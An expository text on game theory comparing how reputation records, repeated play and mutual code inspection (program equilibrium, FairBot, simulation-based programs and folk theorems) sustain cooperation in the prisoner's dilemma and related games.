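Standing rules work best when everybody agrees who is in good standing. Suppose Row defects against Column because Column cheated someone, but an onlooker who never heard about the cheating sees Row as the offender. If the onlooker later defects against Row, people who know the full story may count the onlooker as an offender too. A public record prevents such disagreements, but separate records based on each person's own observations do not. People also may not apply rules this elaborate. Tewolde and colleagues cite evidence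 that human behaviour better fits simpler rules that depend only on what a partner did.

### Who keeps the record

Keeping and reading records takes work. A trader who checks a stranger's past helps to deter cheating for everyone but does the work alone, and a victim cannot undo his loss by reporting an offence. Milgrom and colleagues designed a model to show how an institution could give people reasons to check and to report. They based it on the private judges who applied merchants' own commercial law in medieval Europe.

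Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If both have checked and neither has any, they trade honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which in practice would mean not trading. A trader whose partner cheats him can pay to bring a case, but only if he checked beforehand. The judge investigates and may award damages. He can't force the offender to pay, but if she doesn't, he records the debt and nobody will deal honestly with her again.

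Suppose the payoffs are those in the table and checking costs 1 per deal. Honest trade then yields 4 and exclusion yields 1, so an offender will pay damages of up to 3δ/(1 − δ) to stay in business. The damages must be at least 1, or cheating would still be profitable. They must also cover the victim's cost of bringing a case, or he wouldn't bring one. If a case costs no more than 1, the system works if δ is at least 1/4. If it costs 2, δ must be at least 2/5. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so nobody pays for a case, but the traders pay for checking on every deal.

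The model's historical accuracy is disputed. Milgrom and colleagues connected it with the Champagne fairs, the centre of European long-distance trade in the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and had appointed special wardens for the fairs by the 1170s. By the 1260s these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants at the fairs therefore risked legal penalties as well as a bad reputation. The model shows that records can support trade without coercion, but the fairs are poor evidence that this happened.

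### How players escape a record

A record can only deter someone who has to keep it. On an online marketplace, a seller with bad ratings can often open a new account. If people trust newcomers completely, Row can cheat under a new name in every round and get 6 each time, more than the 5 she would get by being honest. The usual remedy is to impose "dues" on newcomers, for example by requiring them to cooperate once with an established player who defects. If Row cheats and then changes her name, she gains 1 and loses 5 in the next round, so these dues deter her when δ is at least 1/5. But honest newcomers bear this loss too. Wolitzky describes a result by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that if players sometimes make mistakes, free name changes limit average payoffs, however patient the players are.

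Records can also be false. Buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found strong evidence that sellers retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings. A buyer who expected this had a reason to keep quiet about bad service. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings, probably to prevent such retaliation.

The record-keeper may be dishonest too. In an extension of their model, Milgrom and colleagues let the judge threaten to report an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless she pays a bribe. They describe an equilibrium in which traders refuse, because anyone who pays once can expect the same demand every time. A trader who refuses loses one round of trade, but if she paid, she could trade one last time, cheat her partner and give up her reputation. With the table's payoffs and a checking cost of 1, she will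 refuse even a very small bribe only if δ is at least 4/7, well above the 1/4 that was enough when the judge was honest and cases cost little to bring. They think the hardest kind of bribery to prevent is a cheat paying the judge to conceal a real debt.

No record can deter a player who knows that she is making her last deal. A merchant about to retire no longer needs a good reputation, and if her partner doesn't know her plans, she can defect and get 6 instead of 5. If everyone knows which deal is her last, cooperation also fails in earlier deals. Her final partner will defect whatever her record shows, so she gains nothing by cooperating in the deal before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

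### Past acts and present intentions

A public record gives Row information about a partner she has never met, as code inspection also would. But the record covers only what he has done. If Column has dealt honestly a hundred times and means to cheat on the next deal, his record is identical to that of someone who means to stay honest. A player who could read the procedure that will make his decision would find the plan to cheat. (Reputation can also mean a belief about what type of player someone is, which matters in games of known length, but that too is an inference from past conduct.)

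The record deters Column only because cheating would spoil his later deals, so reputation, like repetition, fails if δ is too low. Inspection could stop him from profiting by cheating even on his last deal, provided that his partner reads the procedure he actually uses. It would also help an honest newcomer, who has no record. If others could read her decision procedure, she would not have to make early sacrifices to earn their trust. Under inspection, a cheat would also gain nothing by changing his name if he kept the same procedure. With records, though, Column doesn't have to reveal how he makes decisions or bind himself to a procedure, and his partners need only know what he did.

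## How code inspection sustains cooperation in a single meeting

Game theorists model code inspection as a *program game*. Each player submits a computer program without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the other's text and outputs an action or a probability for each action. The players take these actions once, at the same time, and the base game's payoff table gives the result. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each would like to use the other's space and keep their own closed.

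### The exact-match program

The simplest programs ignore their input and always cooperate or always defect. If players could submit nothing else, they would be playing the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The *exact-match program*, also known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The payoffs for these three programs are as follows, with Row's listed first.

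| | Column: exact match | Column: always cooperate | Column: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: exact match** | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: always cooperate** | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Row: always defect** | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Column submits the exact-match program. If Row submits it too, she gets 5. Any other program has a different text, so Column's program defects against it, and Row gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. She loses at least 4 by deviating, and the same is true of Column, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. Row cannot get the temptation payoff of 6 because Column's program cooperates only with a copy of itself, and the copy cooperates too. Submitting the matching text raises the probability that Column cooperates from 0 to 1, well above the required increase of 1/5.

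Among these three programs, exact match never does worse than "always defect", and it does better against a copy of itself. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can earn Row more than 1 if Column submits "always defect".

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament between such programs. If five players use exact match, five always defect, and everyone meets everyone else once, each exact-match player earns 25 points and each defector 9 under the payoffs in the table. The exact-match players earn more without remembering earlier games or recognising any individual opponent.

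### How a program can recognise its own text

Tennenholtz lets each program refer to its own file. He takes the idea from John von Neumann, who pointed out that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Without a way to refer to its own file, a program seems unable to recognize its own code, because a complete copy of itself stored inside it would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

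Howard's solution is to store only half of the text. His program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the other text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only an identical text passes both checks. Howard wrote the program in plain English and as 37 lines of BASIC. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a *quine*.

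Comparing texts also avoids a circularity that arises when programs respond to each other's actions. If both players follow the rule "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one player matches the other's action while the other does the opposite, no pair of actions fits both rules. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No two prices can satisfy both promises. Checking whether two texts are identical always gives a definite answer, because the texts are fixed before either program runs.

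Several people found the exact-match program. Howard credited the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of studying players who can read each other's code, and learned just before publication that Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) adds that Ariel Rubinstein presented the program in a 1998 book, before Tennenholtz did. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each extended the result from the prisoner's dilemma to a folk theorem.

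### Why no later round is needed

In a repeated game, players can punish a defector only in later rounds, after she has already gained from defecting. In a program game, Column's program reads Row's program before acting, so it can respond to a deviation before Row gains anything from it. Cooperation therefore doesn't depend on how patient Row is or whether the two will meet again.

The punishment also doesn't have to be in anyone's interest when it is carried out. The two firms described earlier earn 10 each at low output, and either can hold its rival to 0 by producing a high output. Suppose both firms submit a program that produces a low output if the two programs' texts are identical and a high output otherwise. A firm that submits a different program earns at most 0 instead of 10, so neither wants to deviate.

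Suppose firm B deviates anyway, with a program that always produces a medium output. Firm A's program responds with a high output, which earns A 5, although a medium output would have earned it 7. A's owners would rather not punish B, but they no longer have a choice, as they would in a repeated game. The two firms also cannot agree to drop the punishment, because it happens at the same time as the deviation.

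The same rigidity hurts both players when a deviation is accidental. If Row makes a typo in her copy of the exact-match program, both players get 1 instead of 5, even if Column would gladly have overlooked it.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The exact-match idea works in any finite game. Tennenholtz proved that the program equilibrium payoffs of a game are its feasible and individually rational payoffs, where "feasible" means the players can reach them by randomising independently.

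In the proof, the players all submit the same agreed text. It lists each player's part in the target outcome, which is either an action or a random mixture of actions. It also specifies, for each player who might deviate, how the others should hold that player to the minimax payoff. When the program runs, it compares the other players' texts with its own, one after another. If it finds one that differs, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted it. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the target outcome. The program must also be told which player it is acting for, since the players may have different parts even though their texts are the same.

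A player who deviates alone gets at most her minimax payoff, and the target payoff is at least that much, so she has no reason to deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program for the unequal payoff pair (5.5, 2.5) works as follows. If the two submitted texts match, Column always cooperates and Row cooperates with probability 1/2. Otherwise, both defect. Column averages 2.5 by submitting this program and gets at most 1 by submitting any other. No equilibrium can give him less than 1, because he could submit a program that always defects.

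The theorem allows many possible agreements but gives the players no rule for choosing among them. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts. A sale goes ahead only if both sign the same contract, so they need to talk first. Even a non-binding conversation can be enough, because once Row expects Column to submit a particular text, she wants to submit it too. Such a conversation does not solve the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

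### What a shared lottery adds

In some games, players do worse if they can only randomise independently, as the two friends choosing where to meet did. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two players each fight or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. The best equal arrangement is to take turns or toss a coin so that exactly one of them fights, which gives each an average of 5. If they randomise independently, the most they can get is 3⅛ each, by each fighting with probability 5/8.

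Kalai and colleagues close this gap with a more general model in which each player chooses a *commitment device*, which selects an action based on the other player's device. A device could be a computer program, a shop's published promise to match its competitors' prices, or a lawyer. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only if the other side's lawyer is flexible too. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do, they cooperate.

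The proof of the theorem uses devices with three parts: a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same plan, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to pick an outcome from the plan. In the fighting game, the plan could be that Row fights and Column gives way if the result is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If Row submits 0.7 and Column 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so Row fights. As long as one player draws a number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other submits, so neither player can bias the result. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions, chosen to hold each other to the minimax payoff. In this game that means fighting, so a player who names a different plan gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5.

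The resulting *commitment folk theorem* covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. Every individually rational payoff pair that the players could reach with a shared random signal is an equilibrium outcome, and one set of devices is enough for all of them. For nearly all games this set has to be infinite, but a finite set can approximate the full result as closely as one likes. The devices are also voluntary, since a player can take an action without committing, and the other player's device cannot respond to which action it is.

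Kalai and colleagues conclude that players can escape a prisoner's dilemma without repetition. But they present their devices as mathematical constructions and leave open which could exist in practice.

### Programs that differ only in a comment

Suppose Row and Column both want to cooperate and both have read about the exact-match program, but each writes it out separately:

- Row: "If the other text is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise defect."
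- Column: "If the other text is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise defect. (Second draft.)"

The comment has no effect on how Column's program works, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces would have the same result. If a population used ten equally common versions, a player would meet her own version one time in ten and average only 1.4. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares such a population to a war between incompatible cliques.

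The players could give each program a list of acceptable texts, but they would have to know the other versions in advance and be sure that those versions would cooperate in return. If Row's program accepts Column's text but Column's accepts only copies of itself, Row gets 0. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that handles the prisoner's dilemma. The programs could then differ elsewhere, but a stray space in the relevant part would still prevent cooperation.

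A more thorough solution is to respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. This brings back the danger of circularity, which researchers have found two ways to avoid.

#### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

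Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this implication because it follows from the programs' definitions. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both cooperate, and each program finds the proof it needs. The argument does not depend on the programs' comments, spacing or even programming language.

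FairBot as defined may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the search to proofs up to a certain length and show that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. When they described these programs to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. By the same logic, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect both find such a proof and defect, even though their rule seems friendlier.

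The time needed to check every possible proof in turn grows exponentially with proof length. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try likely proofs first. If it started with the proof of mutual cooperation, it could finish in a fraction of a second. FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, getting 5 when it could have gotten 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a more demanding program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against an unconditional cooperator and gets 6.

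#### Running the other program

Row's program could run Column's program and copy the result, instead of proving what it will do. If both programs do this, each keeps simulating the other and neither reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε and otherwise run the other program and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. A player who submits "always defect" instead gets 6 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. The average is 1 + 5ε, which is less than the 5 from mutual cooperation if ε is below 4/5. The chain of simulations closely resembles a repeated game.

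Running a program is often easier than proving things about it. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving what a large neural network will output may be difficult or impossible, whereas simulating it only requires running it. Oesterheld proved that his simulating program and a proof-searching program cooperate with each other if ε is small enough. The exact-match program defects against both, so neither can sustain cooperation with it.

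### Programs that never stop

Two programs that run each other without limit never produce actions, and the payoff table does not cover that case, so any theory of program games needs a rule for it. Tennenholtz restricts players to a language without loops, in which every program must finish. Programs in this language can compare texts and play agreed actions, but they cannot run every other program they might meet.

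Howard considered a time limit, which gives an advantage to players with faster computers. Suppose Row has time to work out what Column's program will do, but Column cannot work out what hers will do. If Row's program copies Column's action, Column gets 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates, much as he would if Row had publicly committed to copying him.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows every possible program but multiplies a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1 for each step of computation. A player whose program never stops gets 0. Fortnow suggests a multiplier of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for present-day technology, so a billion steps would reduce the payoff by about 0.1% and a trillion steps by about 63%. This discount reduces the payoff from long computations, much as impatience reduces the value of distant rounds, but it applies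 within a single meeting.

In Fortnow's equilibrium, each player submits an agreed program that first checks whether the other program has the agreed form. If it does, the programs carry out a shared lottery similar to the one Kalai and colleagues use, with the random numbers written into the programs. If it does not, the agreed program runs the other one to find out what it will do, then chooses the action that is worst for the other player. A deviator who submits a program that never finishes, to avoid this punishment, gets a payoff of 0.

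Because the punisher learns the deviator's action before choosing his own, he can hold her below the usual minimax payoff. Suppose Row hides in one of two places and Column looks in one of them. She gets 1 if she escapes and he gets 1 if he finds her. Ordinarily she can escape half the time by hiding at random. If she deviates from the agreed program, Column's program runs hers to compute where she will hide, then looks there. Fortnow does not allow programs to randomise while they run, and tossing a coin before she writes her program does not help, because the program then contains the result. An agreement under which she escapes only a quarter of the time can therefore be an equilibrium.

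Charging for computation also limits which agreements can last. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row might try to avoid the small charge for reading Column's program by submitting "always cooperate". But his program would detect that hers was different and defect, leaving her almost 5 worse off. In a game where Row gets 1 whatever happens, Column cannot punish her, so she will submit the quickest program she can write, and no agreement that requires her program to read Column's will hold. Fortnow's theorem therefore assumes that each player could get more than the punishment payoff. Under that condition, the players can come as close as they like to any payoffs that a shared lottery could give them, provided that these are at least the punishment payoffs and that the charge for computation is small enough.

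## The two folk theorems compared

Repetition and code inspection each have a folk theorem. For two players, the theorems are:

- In a repeated game, every feasible payoff pair that gives each player more than the minimax payoff is an equilibrium outcome if δ is close enough to 1.
- In a program game, every payoff pair that the players can reach by randomising independently, and that gives each of them at least the minimax payoff, is an equilibrium outcome.

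The proofs follow the same plan. The players agree on a target, check whether anyone has deviated from it, and hold any deviator to the minimax payoff m. In a repeated game they check each other's past actions, so a deviator gets one good round before the punishment starts. If b is the most she can get in that round, deviating is worth at most (1 − δ)b + δm. In a program game the programs check each other's texts before anyone acts, so a deviator gets at most m.

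Setting δ to 1 turns the first limit into the second. Players who meet once and can inspect each other can therefore sustain roughly the same outcomes as perfectly patient players who meet repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues, whose commitment devices include a shared lottery, note that their theorem yields the same set of payoffs as the folk theorem for repeated games.

### Patience and temptation

The program game has no δ, and its cooperative equilibrium does not depend on the temptation payoff T. In the repeated game, if T rises from 6 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, grim trigger sustains mutual cooperation only if δ is at least (12 − 5)/(12 − 1) = 7/11, or about 0.64. If T were 1,000, δ would have to be at least about 0.996. Two exact-match programs cooperate in equilibrium whatever T is, because a player who submits a different program faces defection and so never receives T.

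The patience that repetition requires also depends on the target. In the original table, with T = 6, a player who is supposed to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Suppose a coin that both players can see determines what they should do in each round, and Column expects to average v in later rounds if he complies and 1 if he does not. He complies if the 1 he gains by defecting is no more than the δ(v − 1)/(1 − δ) he loses later, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/v.

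A player who averages 5 therefore needs a δ of at least 0.2, one who averages 2.5 needs at least 0.4, and one who averages 1.25 needs at least 0.8. The coin lowers the δ needed to average 2.5, which was about 0.56 when the players took turns. But as v falls towards the minimax payoff of 1, the required δ still rises towards 1.

### Payoffs at the minimax

The pair (5.8, 1), in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates one time in five, gives Column exactly his minimax payoff. It is a program equilibrium. Column gets 1 by submitting the agreed program and at most 1 by submitting any other, so he has no reason to deviate, but also no positive reason to take part.

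In a repeated game, the same lottery in every round fails at any δ below 1. Column gains 1 by defecting, and the punishment doesn't lower his later payoffs, because he was only going to average 1 anyway. The players can fix this by putting his losses first. If δ = 0.8, for example, Column cooperates while Row defects in the first round, and in every later round he cooperates while she cooperates with probability 1/4, as decided by the shared coin. He gets 0 at first and then averages 1.25, which is worth exactly 1 overall, and Row's overall payoff is 5.8. Column is then willing to comply in every round.

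The two theorems therefore differ less at the boundary than their wording suggests, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. The repeated-game theorem does not guarantee that boundary payoffs can be sustained in every game. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem with the same restriction for programs that simulate one another using shared random numbers. Because they derive it from repeated games, it covers only payoffs strictly above the minimax.

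### Taking turns and tossing a shared coin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers on the repeated dilemma usually assume that players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. This holds in the original table, where mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and taking turns averages 3. With T = 12, taking turns averages 6, so the assumption fails.

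Suppose Row defects in the odd rounds and Column in the even ones, while the other cooperates. Row defects first, so she gets 12/(1 + δ) and he gets 12δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 that is about 6.3 and 5.7, and both payoffs approach 6 as δ approaches 1. If they instead take turns defecting in the repeating order Row, Column, Column, Row, the payoffs at δ = 0.9 are closer, at about 6.03 and 5.97.

Taking turns also needs less patience than steady cooperation, because a player gains only 1 by defecting when it is their turn to be exploited, but 7 by defecting in a mutually cooperative round. Under the threat of permanent defection, simple turn-taking is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/11, while steady cooperation requires δ to be at least 7/11. However, turn-taking gives Column more than 5 only if δ is above 5/7.

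Players who meet once cannot take turns. If they randomise independently, they get equal payoffs only by cooperating with the same probability x, and each then averages

5x² + 12x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 10x − 6x².

The maximum is 31/6, or about 5.17, at x = 5/6. The players would reach 6 if exactly one of them defected every time, but this happens only 10 times in 36. Both cooperate 25 times in 36, and both defect once in 36.

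A shared coin flip closes the gap, and Kalai and colleagues describe a contract that creates one without a mediator. Each player puts a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. In the present game, the contract could let Row defect while Column cooperates if the numbers match, and reverse the roles if they differ. As with the lottery described earlier, neither player can bias the result if the other picks at random, and each averages exactly 6.

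The numbers must stay hidden until both players have chosen, or whoever chose second could pick the winning one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the players could instead openly submit large integers, each the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell which, but the player who built the number can easily prove it afterwards by revealing the factors.

The limit of 31/6 follows from Tennenholtz's theorem, which considers only players who each settle on one program. His programs can randomise when they choose an action, while the devices of Kalai and colleagues cannot, yet his theorem covers fewer payoffs. The range of payoffs depends on whether the players may also choose their programs at random. If they may, each player can write a random number into their program's text, and the programs can combine the two numbers into a shared coin flip. The limit therefore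 comes from restricting how players choose programs, not from code inspection itself.

### Credible threats and binding programs

In a repeated game, players need a reason to carry out punishments. Programs punish whether or not their owners would want to, but only if they bind their owners. Suppose two exact-match programs have read each other and Row can still secretly override hers. She would defect and get 6 instead of 5, so the commitment holds her only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 1. If the temptation payoff T were 12, the penalty would have to be more than 7. T plays no part in the program-game theorem, but it determines how strong the commitment has to be. The program must also bind an owner when it punishes. In the market described earlier, a firm that punishes its rival's medium output would gain 2 by overriding its program.

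Somebody must also make sure that the commitments fit together. In Kalai and colleagues' example of shops advertising conditional prices, a newspaper or legal authority has to reject any advertisement that fails to fix a price against every possible rival advertisement. Players in a repeated game need no such supervisor, because each sees what the other did and then acts.

Commitments are less certain to work when the other player cannot see them. Kalai and colleagues report that economists who study delegation disagree on this point. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued that secretly hiring an agent could not really change a game's equilibrium, while Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai argued that it could if threats must be credible.

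### Three or more players

The repeated-game theorem needs an extra condition when there are more than two players, because the group must be able to reward punishers without rewarding the culprit. Tennenholtz's theorem holds for any number of players without this condition. In the earlier game, where three players each get 1 if they all choose the same action and 0 otherwise, credible threats in the repeated game cannot push payoffs below 1/4 each. Programs can reduce everyone's payoff to 0. The agreed text can tell two of the players to choose different actions and, if anybody submits another text, tell the other two to do the same. No player can gain by deviating alone, so in this game the more general theorem only adds an equilibrium that everyone would prefer to avoid.

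With several punishers, the minimax payoff also depends on whether they can coordinate. Suppose a burglar picks one of two doors and two guards stop her only if both stand at the door she picks. If each guard chooses a door independently, they can stop her at most a quarter of the time. If they toss a coin that she cannot see and go to the same door, they stop her half the time. Tennenholtz's punishers randomise independently, so his theorem guarantees the burglar a 3/4 chance of success. Kalai and colleagues let the punishers control a lottery jointly, which reduces this guarantee to 1/2.

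The group also has to identify who defected. Cooper and colleagues give an example with a referee and two partners. Each partner can cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to himself alone. The referee can take 3 from one partner and give it to the other. If both partners cooperate and the referee does nothing, everyone gets 6. A partner who defects alone gets 11, or 8 if the referee takes 3 from him. His payoff falls below 6, to 5, only if the other partner also defects in response, so both other players have to punish him to deter him.

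In a repeated game, everybody sees who defected first. Programs that compare texts can also identify the culprit, because the culprit's text differs from the others. But suppose the referee's program runs one partner's program, chosen at random, and that program defects. That partner may be the culprit or may be punishing the other partner. If the referee guesses wrong, the culprit receives the fine as a reward. Responding to what programs do makes cooperation less dependent on their exact wording, but with three players it can hide who is responsible.

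Both theorems consider only one deviator at a time. Two members of a group of three might gain by deviating together, even if neither would gain alone. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point to work by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz on cooperation that can withstand such coalitions.

### Too many equilibria

Mutual defection and very unequal bargains remain equilibria of both the repeated game and the program game. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a player who demands that the other accept exploitation one time in ten. In the original table, Row would then average 5.1 and Column 4.5 if both are very patient. Column would prefer 5, but he complies because he would otherwise get 1.

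Neither theorem gives the players a reason to expect the equal bargain rather than an unequal one, and both can lose if they expect different bargains. If Row's program contains the equal bargain and Column's contains one that favours him, the texts differ and each player gets 1. In a repeated game, Column might defect in a round when he thinks it is his turn to exploit Row. If Row expected steady cooperation and is using grim trigger, she will defect in every later round.

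Kalai and colleagues suggest that the choice under transparency could be narrowed if whoever supplies the commitment devices offered only those that lead to efficient or fair outcomes, as an estate agent might offer only balanced contracts. Mutual defection would still be possible if players could decline the devices. A repeated game has no obvious counterpart to this supplier, because players make up their own strategies.

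*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) gets a single answer by giving up Nash equilibrium. To test for a Nash equilibrium, we check whether Row would gain by changing her choice while Column's stays fixed. Fourny instead assumes that the players would predict each other correctly whatever they chose. They rule out every outcome that gives a player less than she could guarantee herself, then repeat the test on the outcomes that are left. In the payoff table, the first step removes the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other. Only (5, 5) and (1, 1) remain, so cooperating now guarantees 5, and the next step removes mutual defection.

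Fourny's method leaves at most one outcome, which is always efficient, but in some games it leaves none. It assumes a link between the players' choices, whereas in a program game the link exists because the programs read each other. Folk theorems for program games keep Nash's test and apply it to the choice of program. Row changes her program while Column's stays fixed, but his then acts differently because it reads hers. The drawback of keeping Nash's test is that many outcomes pass it.

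### Does transparency just change the game?

In a true prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so some critics say rational players have no way to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economists Ken Binmore and Robert Sugden for this view. Binmore had proposed studying players who read each other's programs, but LaVictoire and colleagues point out that he still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

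The criticism extends easily to program games. Row now chooses between programs instead of between cooperating and defecting, and "always defect" does not dominate the exact-match program. Transparency seems to have replaced the dilemma with an easier game.

Repetition does the same. Suppose each player can choose only between a conditional strategy and always defecting. The conditional strategy is grim trigger in the repeated game and exact match in the program game. Row's average payoffs are then:

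| | Repetition, δ = 0.5 | Code inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **Both use the conditional strategy** | 5 | 5 |
| **Only Column uses it** | 3.5 | 1 |
| **Both always defect** | 1 | 1 |
| **Only Row uses it** | 0.5 | 1 |

In the repetition column, the prisoner's dilemma has become a *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a hare otherwise, so hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria. The code inspection column is similar, but trying to cooperate is safer. Against a defector, a player who uses grim trigger gets 0.5 instead of 1, while one who submits the exact-match program loses nothing. Repetition and transparency both change the game, so anyone who rejects transparency as a remedy for that reason must also reject repetition.

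Howard also compared the two. He considered self-recognition a solution to the one-shot dilemma in the same sense that tit-for-tat is a solution to the repeated dilemma, because a population that uses either strategy always cooperates and a small group of invaders cannot exploit it.

Howard also answered a version of the objection that applies only to programs, which is that if both players submit the same text, there is really only one player and no dilemma. He replied that the programs need to match only in the part that plays the dilemma, and compared them to twins, who share genes but are separate individuals. One could even write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. Matching programs also don't merge the players' interests, since Row still cares only about her own payoff and would take 6 if she could get it.

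The objection is right that neither folk theorem shows that anyone should cooperate in a single meeting where the players cannot read each other and nothing later depends on what they do. The theorems show what becomes possible when players meet repeatedly or can read each other, so it matters whether people are ever in either situation.

Here repetition has the stronger case, at least among humans. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, reports that somewhat more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks they are following habits that suit the repeated games of everyday life. One of his examples is an experiment by the anthropologist Jean Ensminger among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants immediately recognised a game about contributing to a common fund as *harambee*, the custom of collecting money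 for village projects such as schools. The participants gave generously, although the experiment, unlike the real custom, had no penalty for giving nothing. When people play such games repeatedly with new partners, about 90% end up contributing nothing.

Binmore is far more sceptical about transparency. He rejects the idea that people reliably reveal their intentions through facial expressions or other signs, which he calls the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and points out that newspapers are full of successful deceit. This is a good reason to doubt that reading faces can substitute for inspecting code. The objection is weaker for programs, which can compare texts without judging anyone's sincerity. To deceive a program, a player would have to submit one text and act on another, and whether she could depends on who runs the programs and how securely.

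## When nested simulation is the same game as repetition

The folk theorems for repeated games and program games support similar payoffs, but the games differ. Kovarik and colleagues describe a way of playing a single meeting that is strategically the same as a repeated game, with the same equilibria and thresholds. The players watch each other's behaviour in simulations, without reading each other's code.

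Suppose Row and Column are two computer agents who will play the prisoner's dilemma once. A machine holds a copy of each agent's code. Before they act, the machine simulates their meeting and shows them both the result.

### Why a single simulation fails

Suppose first that the simulated agents have no screen of their own. An agent who has watched a simulation then knows that she is real. Column's action can no longer depend on Row's, so Row gains 1 by defecting, and the same is true for Column. Column might plan to cooperate in reality only if Row cooperates in the simulation, but he would not follow through. The real agents defect whatever the screen shows, so the simulated agents cannot help them by cooperating. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

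Adding more levels does not help if their number is fixed. If the machine always runs exactly three nested simulations, agents who have watched three meetings know they are real.

### Simulations of uncertain depth

In *recursive joint simulation*, the simulated agents also have a screen. Whenever a pair of agents is about to act, in reality or in a simulation, the machine tries to simulate their situation and succeeds with probability δ. If the attempt fails, the agents act immediately. If it succeeds, they watch the simulation and every simulation nested inside it before acting. Only the real agents' actions earn payoffs. The probability is written δ, like the discount factor, because it will play the same role.

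Suppose the machine succeeds three times and then fails, which happens about 7% of the time at δ = 0.9. Four pairs of agents act, starting with the deepest. The table shows what each pair does if both players use grim trigger, and what each pair does if Row instead starts defecting after watching one meeting.

| Who acts | Meetings watched | Both use grim trigger | Row defects after one meeting |
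|---|---|---|---|
| **Deepest simulation** | 0 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| **Middle simulation** | 1 | Both cooperate | Only Row defects |
| **Top simulation** | 2 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| **Real agents** | 3 | Both cooperate and get 5 | Both defect and get 1 |

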